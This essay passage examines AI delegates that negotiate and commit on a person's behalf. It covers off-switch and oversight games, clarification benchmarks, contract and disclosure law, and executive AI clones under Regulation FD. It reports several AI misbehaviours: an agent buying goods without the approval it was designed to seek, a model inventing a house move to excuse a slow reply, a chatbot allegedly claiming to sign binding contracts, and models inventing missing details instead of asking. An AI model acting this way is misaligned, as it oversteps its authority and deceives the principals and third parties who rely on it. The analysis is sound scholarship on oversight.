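*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, uses a very similar calculation to model whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. It wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

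The game's main theorem is that waiting is never worse than the robot's other options if the person decides rationally. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person. With *U* as the action's value to the person, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two numbers:

- the average value of *U* when it is positive, times the probability that it is positive;
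- the average size of *U* when it is negative, times the probability that it is negative.

For the price lock, these are 0.95 × $90,000 = $85,500 and 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. Waiting is therefore worth $10,000 more than committing at once, as before. Asking is never the worse choice under the theorem because it is free in the game, so a designer has to subtract *c*.

The theorem also relies on the person being rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They then allow for people who sometimes choose badly. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

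Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's real value, and *C* is the event that they override the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and the person chooses well, and less when the robot has good reason to be confident but the person often overrules it anyway.

An executive who approves requests on her phone between meetings may not choose well. Suppose she notices only a fraction *q* of the deals that she would reject on reflection. Asking her then saves *q*(1 − *p*)*L* instead of (1 − *p*)*L*. In the price-lock example, that is less than the $2,000 cost of asking if *q* is below 0.2.

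Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a delegate extremely unsure of itself reduces its usefulness, particularly when it has many actions to choose from, and that the best level of uncertainty is the one the evidence supports. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players have private information, and describes the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises the Bayesian version because its robot never learns what the person prefers, and builds a version in which the robot learns from the person's preferences.

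Later models add costs. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a human who each know something the other doesn't. Sending a question has one cost, and reviewing the action has another, which the human pays only if her own information gives her a reason to look. In a simple case, asking is worthwhile when the chance that she would object, multiplied by the difference between the loss avoided and the cost of review, exceeds the cost of sending the question. If the $2,000 in the price-lock example consists of $500 to send the question and $1,500 to review the deal, asking is worthwhile because 0.05 × ($200,000 − $1,500) = $9,925, which is more than $500. So a question that the executive can dismiss at a glance costs less than one that always needs her full attention.

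*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which an AI either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or checks. The human can change an action only if the AI has asked, like an executive who isn't watching her delegate's inbox. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on costs and rewards, the AI can't benefit from acting more independently at the human's expense. These conditions don't hold automatically, and Overman and Bayati treat them as requirements for the system's designer. They also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the AI and one as the human, on simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock or placing trades. The models learned to ask and check mainly at the risky steps and committed fewer safety violations.

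*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same research group, sets out the broader theory to which the off-switch game belongs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, including by asking.

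The paper's office-supplies example shows why watching a person's choices isn't enough to learn her preferences. She can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she makes two paperclips, the item she prefers, a robot that assumes she is only pleasing herself will overestimate her preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. An executive's past orders may mislead a delegate in the same way, and she can correct the misunderstanding with a sentence about how much a fixed price is worth to her.

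Both games assume that the person has settled preferences and that the machine only aims to serve them. An executive may not have thought about price locks until the question comes up, and the company that built her delegate may earn a commission from the supplier. The games also don't include a third party, so they can't show what the supplier is entitled to believe while the delegate waits.

### Whether models ask

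Experiments in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggest that current models often notice an ambiguity but don't ask about it. The models could often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but they rarely raised the problem when simply answering it. Giving them relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the query was ambiguous. This is worrying for delegates with access to a principal's whole email archive, since the extra material may make them ask less even when it doesn't contain the answer.

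*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several related tests. One of them, ClarifyMT-Bench, found that ten models asked too rarely and that the problem got worse as conversations went on, which is a bad sign for negotiations. Another, Noisy-ToolBench, removed information from requests that required software tools, and models tended to invent the missing details instead of asking. With a price lock, the invented detail could be the quantity. A third test, CLAMBER, found that models struggle to ask good questions about an ambiguity even when they detect it.

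*AgentAbstain* adds a control by pairing cases in which the system should hold back with similar ones in which it should act, so a system can't do well just by asking every time. A test made up only of ambiguous requests would give full marks to a delegate that sought approval even for trivial purchases.

Telling a model to ask when unsure is unlikely to be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports that the habit of settling on one interpretation is hard to remove by prompting alone. In its example, someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019, and a standard model combines the two into a wrong answer. The researchers instead trained a model on when and how to ask by rewarding questions that recover the missing information. For the price lock, "Do you want a fixed price for the whole year, even if the market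 falls?" would be much better than "Any thoughts on this supplier?"

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a system that asks the user a follow-up question when a tool call fails because information is missing. This works when a booking site rejects a form with no date, but not when the delegate sends an email accepting a price lock, because sending the email causes no error.

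Products have had the same problem. OpenAI designed Operator, its 2025 web-browsing system, to ask before any significant or irreversible step. Desai and Riedl report that it nevertheless bought a dozen eggs for a Washington Post reporter without asking. The reporter learned of the $31.43 charge, which included fees, from a credit card alert. For large commitments, it's safer to have separate software require the person's approval than to rely on the model to flag its own uncertainty.

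### Wording a provisional reply

While the executive considers the price lock, the delegate still has to tell the supplier something. It could write:

> I can confirm next month's order of 3,000 units at $41. I can't agree to the one-year price. Ms Lindqvist has your offer, and there is no agreement on it unless she accepts in writing. I expect her answer by noon tomorrow. Could you keep the offer open until then?

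This separates what the delegate has authority to agree to from what still needs confirmation. It also says who has to confirm and how, so the supplier knows not to set aside 40,000 units yet. The delegate may also have inferred from past orders that Ms Lindqvist likes fixed prices. In a friendlier setting, such as arranging a meeting, it could share an inference as long as it labelled it: "She usually prefers mornings, but I haven't checked this date with her." In a negotiation, telling the supplier what she probably wants would weaken her position, so that belongs in the message to her:

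> The supplier offers $41 a unit for 12 months if we commit to 40,000 units. Your instructions don't mention contracts longer than three months. Your past orders suggest you prefer fixed prices, but I found nothing on where you expect the market to go. The offer ends at 5 p.m. today, and I've asked for more time. Should I accept, decline or propose other terms?

Desai and Riedl recommend explanations of this kind before any step the user can't reverse, because the user can then correct a misunderstanding or add a limit. The message needs to include the supplier's exact terms, or the executive may approve a deal the supplier hasn't offered.

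The delegate should also be careful about haggling while it waits. In common-law countries, a counter-offer generally ends the original offer, but a question about the terms doesn't. Asking "Is $40 possible?" is therefore safer than saying "We'll take it at $40", which could end the company's chance to accept $41 and give the supplier a new offer to accept.

Lawyers often use the phrase "subject to contract" for this purpose. In English law it normally means that the parties are still negotiating and that either can withdraw until they make a formal contract, even if they have agreed on every term. But the parties can drop this condition expressly or by their conduct. If the delegate writes "subject to contract" on Monday and asks for the first delivery on Tuesday, and the company then accepts and pays for the goods, a court may find that there is a contract. American courts also give weight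 to such language but look at the whole exchange to decide whether the parties meant to be bound.

Some preliminary agreements are binding. If the parties have settled all the terms and plan a formal document only as a record, a court may enforce the deal without that document. If they have left terms open but clearly committed to negotiating, some American courts will require them to negotiate in good faith, though English courts have generally refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate. A delegate therefore takes a risk if it writes, "We have a deal in principle, and legal will tidy up the paperwork."

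Even a promise about procedure can have legal effect. In a judgment quoted by legalguide.ie, the court found that a council that had invited bids had a limited contractual duty to consider a bid, though not to accept it. The judge required confidence that the parties had intended to create legal relations and had agreed to what the claimant alleged. A delegate that tells five suppliers "we'll consider every offer we receive by noon on Friday" may be making a small commitment of this kind.

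Vague hedges often fail because they express doubt without withholding agreement. "That should be fine, I think" sounds like a slightly nervous yes. Courts go by what the words convey, and under Australian law, as the law firm Thomson Geer explains, internal limits on authority count only if someone has told the third party about them. So if the delegate writes "should be fine" because its *p* is 0.95, the supplier may still have a contract. "I can't accept this without her approval" is no more doubtful in tone, but it tells the supplier that nobody has accepted yet. (Hedged opinions given to investors come under separate rules in securities law.)

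### The cost of asking too often

One objection is that a delegate that keeps asking isn't much use. An assistant that needs approval for each sentence of an email, for example, saves its principal little more than typing. Desai and Riedl accept that confirming every action may frustrate users, and they cite DeMott's observation that monitoring a human agent too closely is cumbersome.

Constant checking can also stop working as a safeguard. The law firm ZwillGen describes a financial adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 clients or accounts that an AI manages, but can't in practice exercise judgment over any particular decision. Approval from such an adviser satisfies a procedure but catches few mistakes. In the terms used earlier, each extra question lowers *q* for all the others.

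The rule for when to ask excludes most small questions. If a mistaken order of printer paper would cost $30 and asking costs $5, the delegate should order without asking whenever *p* is above about 0.83. For decisions that recur, it can ask about the whole class. Suppose each of 12 monthly orders carries an expected loss of $4 and asking costs $10. Asking about a single order isn't worth $10, but the expected loss across all 12 is $48, so it's worth asking once for a standing instruction.

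More seriously, a delegate that looks at decisions one at a time can miss a large combined risk. A supplier could split the price lock into 12 monthly ones, each with a possible loss of about $16,700. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss on each is about $830, well below the $2,000 cost of asking, so the delegate would sign all 12 without asking. If the executive expects prices to fall, the delegate will probably be wrong about most of them together, and the company will lose nearly as much as on the annual contract. The delegate therefore has to add up the expected losses on related commitments before comparing the total with the cost of asking.

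For some work, the delegate will still have to ask questions often, particularly when the amounts are large and the principal's views are hard to predict. It can save her time by collecting the terms, checking the facts and drafting the reply, but she will have to make most of the decisions herself.

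## What a delegate should refuse to say

Asking the principal first resolves most doubts about whether to commit her, but her approval can't make a false statement true. If the piano seller asks "Are you a real person?", "yes" would be false even if the buyer approved it. Other statements would be fine with her approval, but could harm her so much without it that the delegate shouldn't send them based on a guess, even a good one.

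Refusing here means leaving out a particular statement. The delegate can nearly always write something else that is true and keeps the deal alive.

### Statements that need permission

A delegate shouldn't claim authority it doesn't have. The third party usually can't check the claim, and can't sue the AI if it is false. Answering accurately is harder when the delegate has some authority, but less than the question asks about. Suppose a delegate has been ordering a company's printer paper for a year and the stationer asks, "Are you authorised to buy for the company?" If the delegate just says yes, the stationer might reasonably send over a two-year furniture contract. An accurate answer would be "I can order paper, up to $500 a month."

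The owner of a bridal design business has sued OpenAI over what would be an extreme case of false authority. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the case, Craddock v. OpenAI, which was filed in California on 7 July 2026. The plaintiff alleges that she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness from midnight to 5 a.m. one night in July 2025, then asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. ChatGPT allegedly replied with what it presented as an electronic signature and told her it was binding under the federal E-SIGN Act. She claims breach of that contract, misrepresentation and violations of consumer protection law.

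Even if her allegations are true, the contract claim looks difficult. Because E-SIGN requires attribution, she would have to show that ChatGPT was signing for OpenAI and not just producing text at her request. The Hangzhou court rejected a similar argument about the 100,000-yuan promise, though under Chinese law. Her misrepresentation claims don't need a valid signature. They rest partly on the allegation that OpenAI encouraged users to rely on ChatGPT by having it speak authoritatively in the first person. The case went to Alex Tse, the judge who dismissed the claim about Substack's chatbot.

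ChatGPT should answer any such request with "I can't sign anything for OpenAI." The user's agreement can't change that, because only OpenAI could give permission.

A delegate also needs evidence before it tells someone that its principal has read, seen or agreed with something. If a buyer's delegate writes to the seller, "She's read your inspection report," and the report mentions a cracked soundboard, the buyer will struggle to complain about the crack later. The delegate may well have read the report, and agency law often treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal. Courts might extend that rule to software, but that wouldn't make it true that she read the report. If the records show only that someone opened the file from her account on Tuesday, the delegate can report that and add that it doesn't know whether she read it.

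Clones run into this problem constantly because they write "I think" on behalf of someone who may never have thought about the subject. When Lennybot gave an opinion in Rachitsky's voice on peanut brittle for children, the opinion probably wasn't his. A standing label helps, such as "I'm an AI version of Lenny, working from what he has published." For a question with consequences, such as whether he would invest in the company, the clone should say it doesn't know his view.

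Admissions and waivers need the principal's express approval. She may know facts that the delegate doesn't, such as that the scratch on the floor was there before her movers arrived, and the other side can keep the email as evidence. "I'm sorry to hear about your floor" expresses sympathy, but "I'm sorry we scratched your floor" concedes fault, and software that tends towards warm phrasing can easily slip from one to the other. A delegate can also waive a claim without noticing. If the seller asks to deliver on Monday instead of Saturday, "Monday is fine" may give up any claim for the delay, while "She can take delivery on Monday, and I'll ask her about the extra van hire" leaves the claim open.

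Finally, a delegate shouldn't reveal its principal's confidences or her bargaining limit unless she allows it. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. She has mentioned in another conversation that she is pregnant, and ChatGPT should leave that out. It can easily do so if it just proposes another restaurant, but if it asks for a place "with no raw fish, and good alcohol-free drinks", some of the colleagues will guess that she is pregnant.

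The other side may also phrase a request for a secret as an instruction, as in the fake compliance check in Liu's tests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, says Claude should treat instructions inside emails, documents and search results as information, not commands. So if a seller writes "State your maximum budget to continue," the delegate learns what the seller wants but has no obligation to comply.

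### Statements that no permission can cure

A person must perform some acts herself. If the law requires a witness to swear to what she saw, no one else can take the oath for her, including an AI delegate. The Restatement gives the general rule that an agent's performance of a nondelegable act doesn't count as the principal's. An oath is useful because the witness vouches for something she knows and risks punishment for perjury if she lies, and a delegate can do neither.

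The trouble is that such acts don't always look solemn. American federal law lets people replace many sworn statements with a written declaration "under penalty of perjury", which needs no notary and may appear on a website as a box to tick. A delegate that fills in forms could tick it along with the box for the newsletter. It can draft the declaration and fill in dates from her records, but it should stop there and leave her to read and sign it. (Company officers' certifications of accounts raise the same problem.)

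A principal also can't make a lie acceptable by ordering it. If a delegate tells buyers that a piano has never needed repair when its owner knows that it has, a buyer may be able to cancel the sale and claim damages. The owner's instruction to lie would be evidence of fraud. Inventing a competing offer can be just as serious. In Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp. (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a rival's higher offer for the premises.

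Keeping a confidence can come close to lying. A seller may not want to discuss her piano's history, and in a private sale she often doesn't have to volunteer it. But if her delegate writes "the case was restored in 2019" and leaves out that a technician repaired the soundboard the same year, a buyer could reasonably assume no other work was done. Courts can treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation. The delegate should either give both facts, with the seller's permission, or decline to discuss repairs.

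A delegate also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, because the answer affects how much that person should rely on what it writes. A seller who knows she is dealing with software may ask the buyer to confirm the price before she turns anyone else away. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's version of the rule, which applies even when Claude is playing another AI character. Sometimes it is unclear whether the question is sincere. A seller who writes "lol, are you a robot? You reply so fast" may be joking, but the delegate loses little by answering "Yes, I'm her AI assistant." The rule does not cover a principal who has asked her own clone to stay in character for a game, because she already knows it is an AI.

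### The developers' published rules

Many delegates run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so how they treat third parties depends partly on Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which take different approaches.

Askell and colleagues separate "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from everyone else in the conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. In a negotiation, which is one of their examples, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. If Claude is buying a piano for someone, it may keep the buyer's price limit private and press for a lower price, but it shouldn't tell the seller anything false. If the other party is an AI, Claude should be courteous as long as that AI is, and can become suspicious if it turns hostile.

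The rule on admitting to being an AI is worded more narrowly. As Mowshowitz quotes it, it protects "a user", and a piano seller isn't a user as the constitution uses the term. The general duty of honesty to the other party still covers the seller, but it would be better if Anthropic extended the specific rule to anyone who asks.

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This definition doesn't specifically mention the other side in a negotiation. Another value, care, involves following social and professional norms and attending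 to the circumstances of those affected, who certainly include a seller. But norms are a less definite basis for honesty than Anthropic's sentence about negotiation, because bluffing is the norm in haggling.

On consequential actions, OpenAI is the more specific of the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old one and picks out several rules that matter for delegates:

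- The model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.
- It shouldn't act on a forecast of the user's eventual choice as if the user had already chosen.
- It shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A delegate that may not sign a lease therefore can't have another AI sign it instead.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

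The second rule is close to the legal position that a good guess about a principal's wishes doesn't give anyone authority. But OpenAI has also made the principle on controlling and communicating side effects "user-level", so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. A seller who might lose other buyers because of a delegate's mistake would be better off if the user couldn't override that principle.

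Askell and colleagues rely more on judgment. They want Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. They expect to add more detailed guidance for settings in which Claude works with greater autonomy. They also want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with ones that make it more cautious, so a business can easily get Claude to stop discussing a topic. In their example, an airline forbids talk of the weather, presumably so that customers don't take it as advice about delays, and Claude should tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. Under this approach, Claude should be much more reluctant to follow an instruction to claim a power that the business never gave it.

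Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Products also need their own controls. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), Dots users define what the software may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the software acts.

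### Legal duties to disclose an AI

The European Union goes further than a rule against false denials. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. They must learn this by the first interaction, whether or not they ask, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

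The duty falls on the provider, so for Muse, Meta rather than the buyer would have to make sure that a piano seller in Lyon gets the notice. The exception for obvious cases probably doesn't help much with email, because a polite message from a buyer's own account isn't obviously from an AI in the way a chat window with a robot icon may be.

Article 50 has a separate rule for deepfakes, meaning generated images, audio or video that could pass for a real person. PYMNTS's *Executives Using AI Avatars Face a Patchwork of Regulations* describes it as a duty to disclose clearly that the content is artificial. It applies to anyone who uses the system professionally, so a company that sends out an avatar of its chief executive has to label it, but someone who makes one of herself for a family party doesn't. A third rule requires providers to mark generated content in a form that other software can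 detect. The EU's 2026 amendments gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with that marking rule. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly and conspicuously disclosing the bot avoids liability. "Online" means on a public-facing website or app, so the law may not cover private email. A delegate that claimed to be human but was truthful about everything else might not break the law either.

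A delegate that does only the minimum that local law requires would therefore treat sellers in Lyon and Los Angeles differently. Identifying itself as an AI in the first message everywhere is simpler and protects the principal's reputation. Taras Tymoshchuk, a software company founder whom PYMNTS interviewed, warned that clients who weren't told beforehand may see it as fraud when they discover they were talking to an avatar.

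### What a refusal gives away

A delegate can reveal a secret by refusing to discuss it. Suppose employees think there is a 20% chance that their company is in merger talks, and one of them asks the chief executive's clone. The clone declines to answer in 90% of cases when there are talks and in 10% of cases when there aren't. Once it has declined, the probability of talks is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

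The clone has disclosed no fact about a merger, and yet the employee now has good reason to think there is one. If it declines every question about mergers, its refusal tells the employee nothing and the probability stays at 20%. What matters is the ratio between the two refusal rates:

| Declines when there are talks | Declines when there are none | Probability of talks after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
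| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The middle policy is less safe than it looks because a clone talks to many people. If it decides separately each time whether to refuse, and ten employees compare notes after ten refusals, the probability rises to about 94%. Even a small difference in refusal rates can raise the probability a lot if people can keep asking.

The refusal therefore has to depend on the topic of the question and never on the true answer. That is difficult for a model that knows the secret and weighs up each question separately, since a harmless answer will always seem more helpful than a refusal. A fixed rule outside the model would be more reliable, as would keeping the merger papers out of the clone's files, though people could still draw conclusions if it answered freely on mergers one week and stopped the next. (Companies that say "no comment"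 to investors have the same problem, with securities law on top.)

Suppose a piano seller asks a buyer's delegate, "Could she go to $1,000?" If the delegate answers "no" whenever that's true and "I can't discuss that" whenever it isn't, the seller can infer that the second reply means yes. The delegate should therefore decline to answer in both cases. The drawback is that this policy also rules out some useful truthful answers, such as denying a false rumour about a merger that is worrying the staff.

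### Bluffing and the case for fewer refusals

A principal could fairly object that these refusals make her delegate a worse negotiator than she is. People bluff when they haggle, and expect others to. A seller who says he "can't possibly go below $1,100" will often accept less. American courts have generally tolerated lies about how much someone is willing to pay more than lies about the goods or about rival offers, and lawyers have their own professional rules on how far they may bluff. If the buyer could write "$850 is the most I can do" herself without legal trouble, it seems odd for her software to refuse. Askell and colleagues also warn against excessive caution, writing that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

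I think this objection is right about many refusals. A delegate doesn't need to give reasons for an offer, correct the seller's guesses about its principal's budget, or show any enthusiasm for the piano. It can open at $600 and let the seller wait. It can turn down a Friday viewing with "She can't make Friday" without explaining that she'd rather go to the cinema. None of this requires a false statement, and a delegate that refused to do it would be useless for haggling.

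The objection is weaker for false statements about the limit itself. One problem is that a bluff is less convincing when everybody's software makes it. Suppose 30% of buyers who make an offer are at their limit, and their delegates always say so. If the other 70% have delegates that falsely say the same thing 80% of the time, a seller who hears that an offer is the buyer's limit should believe it with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35%. That is hardly more than the 30% she started with, so truthful buyers can no longer convince her. One person's bluffs do little damage to anyone else's credibility, but a single model may be haggling for millions of people. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic on the broader point that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more influential.

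It is also doubtful that a model allowed to lie about a budget would lie only about that. In Project Deal, Claude made up a house move to excuse a slow reply, though no one had told it to deceive anyone. During a fast exchange, the model would have to distinguish a permitted lie about the budget from a lie about a rival seller, which could be fraud.

Still, a buyer with an honest delegate will sometimes pay more than one with a dishonest delegate would, if the seller bluffs well and doesn't know or care which software she is dealing with. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices, which is slightly reassuring, but the experiment didn't compare honest delegates with lying ones.

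The buyer can recover much of the loss by not telling the delegate her real limit. If she would pay $900, she can authorise it to agree to $850 and require it to ask her about anything higher. The delegate can then truthfully say "I can't agree to more than $850", and $850 is the highest figure a shrewd seller can learn from it. It still shouldn't write "She'll never pay more than $850", because it doesn't know that.

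## Executives and investors

On 24 April 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the Pennsylvania bank Customers Bancorp, read his remarks for nearly half an hour on the bank's earnings call with analysts and investors. Sidhu told listeners about the clone only afterwards, calling it "a live demonstration" of the bank's use of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026), the chief financial officer, Mark McCollom, stressed that his own presentation "was me the whole time", and the analyst Kelly Motta spoke of still recovering from the shock. Sidhu answered the analysts' questions himself. The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the following Monday, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought of the clone, because the bank had just reported its results, including a bad property loan.

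Sidhu called this "a first in the history of public-company earnings calls", but Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had used an avatar for his part of an earnings call in May 2025. PC Gamer's *Zoom's Eric Yuan becomes second CEO to use AI avatar* quotes the avatar as saying it was "proud to be among the first". According to Business Today's *Tech CEOs use AI avatars for earnings calls* (2025), Yuan's avatar explained what it was, and the video also carried a label. The same month, the payments company Klarna, which hadn't yet listed its shares, released an 83-second results video that began, "It's me, or rather, my AI avatar." Sidhu's audience, unlike Yuan's and Klarna's, found out afterwards that AI had been used.

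The delay probably didn't break American securities law, which mainly concerns whether a company misleads investors about something important to the value of their shares. If Sidhu approved the text, it matters little who read it aloud. But some investors run executives' voices through software that looks for signs of stress, and they would have been analysing a machine's voice. The bank could have announced this at the start and lost only the surprise.

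### Reading a script and taking questions

Zoom's avatars read a script that the user types, according to TechSpot, so lawyers can check every word before investors hear it. A few technical risks remain, such as the software misreading "fifteen" as "fifty" or a colleague uploading last week's draft. Otherwise the company is in much the same position as if its chief executive had read the text aloud.

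Live questions are riskier because analysts choose the subject and nobody can approve the answers in advance. On the Customers Bancorp call, Motta asked how AI would affect revenue and invited either Sidhu or his AI version to reply. The human Sidhu answered that he hoped to show results by the end of the year, "definitely into 2027". Executives often improvise forecasts like this, but a legal commentary in Law360 warns that one sentence on a call can be enough to let a shareholder lawsuit proceed. Disney's Bob Iger has joked that he looks forward to AI doing earnings calls for him, according to Orrick's *Investor Relations and Generative AI* (2023). The AI clones that staff already consult could do a version of this now.

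A company that builds a clone for investors has to decide how much information to give it. A clone with this quarter's sales figures may reveal them to an investor, and Regulation FD deals with private leaks of this kind. Giving the clone only published documents avoids that risk, but it may then repeat in December something that was true in February and no longer is. Rule 10b-5 deals with false or misleading statements.

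### Regulation FD and private chats

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Regulation FD ("Fair Disclosure") in 2000. Companies had been giving early warning of their earnings to favoured analysts and large investors, who could trade before everyone else found out. Under the rule, a company that gives material nonpublic information to certain outsiders must also give it to the public. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which explains the rule, lists earnings, mergers, new products and the loss of a major contract among the subjects that companies should check carefully, though none is automatically material.

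eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* currently restricts what a company may tell brokers, investment advisers, large institutional investors, investment funds and any shareholder who could foreseeably trade on the information. The company may still confide in people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, or who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The rule does not cover ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and journalists.

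A clone on a public website talks to unidentified people, whereas a human investor-relations officer usually knows who is calling. A customer who asks the clone when a product will be back in stock may also own 10,000 shares, so the clone should treat everyone as a restricted listener.

Regulation FD applies only to disclosures outside the company, so it doesn't cover clones like Circle's while they talk only to staff. Insider-trading law still applies to those staff, so an employee who learns from the clone that the quarter is going badly could break the law by selling shares.

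#### Agent or channel?

The rule applies to "an issuer, or any person acting on its behalf". The issuer is the company whose securities investors hold. Under eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*, a person acting on its behalf can be a senior official (including directors, executive officers and investor- or public-relations officers) or any other officer, employee or agent who regularly communicates with market professionals or shareholders.

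The rule also applies when the issuer itself discloses something, so a company would gain little by arguing that its clone is neither a senior official nor an agent, since software can't be an agent in law. A clone that the company runs and presents as its chief executive's double is best seen as one of the company's own channels, like its website or a recorded phone message. The SEC also warned in 2000 that companies couldn't avoid the rule by having someone the rule doesn't cover pass on the information. A senior manager who directed such a disclosure would be responsible for it.

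Companies may even be more exposed with a clone than with an employee. Under the rule, an employee who tips off a friend in breach of a duty to the company isn't acting on the company's behalf. Software owes the company no such duty, so this exception would not obviously cover a clone that ignored an instruction to keep quiet about earnings.

A clone open to everyone can still disclose information selectively, because each answer reaches only the investor who asked. Public disclosure requires filing a Form 8-K with the SEC or using another method "reasonably designed to provide broad, non-exclusionary distribution of the information". A conference call qualifies if the public gets proper notice and can listen. In 2013, after investigating a Facebook post by Netflix's chief executive, the SEC accepted that companies could use social media for disclosure if they had told investors which channels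 to watch. A company could perhaps publish every answer its clone gives on a page it had announced in this way, but the investor who asked must not see the answer before everyone else does.

An analyst could also get material information from a clone by asking a long series of small questions. The SEC lets companies give an analyst an immaterial fact that happens to complete the analyst's picture of the business, which it calls a "mosaic", but it doesn't let them break material information into harmless-looking pieces. A person in investor relations would become suspicious if an analyst asked forty questions about overtime at one factory, but a clone that treats each chat separately wouldn't detect the pattern. The analyst may also have software that can keep asking all night.

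#### Intent and the deadline

A disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must tell the public at the same time if the disclosure is intentional, and promptly afterwards if it is unintentional.

With a clone, no person makes the disclosure, so a regulator would probably look at the people who set it up. If they gave it the draft results and let shareholders question it, they would look reckless. If they gave it only published documents and it happened to guess the quarter's earnings correctly, it's doubtful that the company disclosed anything, although the investor couldn't tell the guess from a leak.

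The SEC said in 2000 that a misjudgment might be reckless in a prepared statement but excusable in an impromptu answer to an unexpected question. A company would want to claim this leniency for a clone because the clone composes its answers on the spot. The claim is weak for predictable questions, such as those about earnings, because the company had months before launch to decide how the clone should handle them.

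"Promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable. The latest permissible time is 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure, or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange if that is later. The official must also know, or be reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and nonpublic. In a normal trading week, the limits would work like this:

| Senior official learns of the leak | 24 hours later | Next day's trading starts | Latest time to publish |
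|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 2 p.m. |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Saturday, 6 p.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. |

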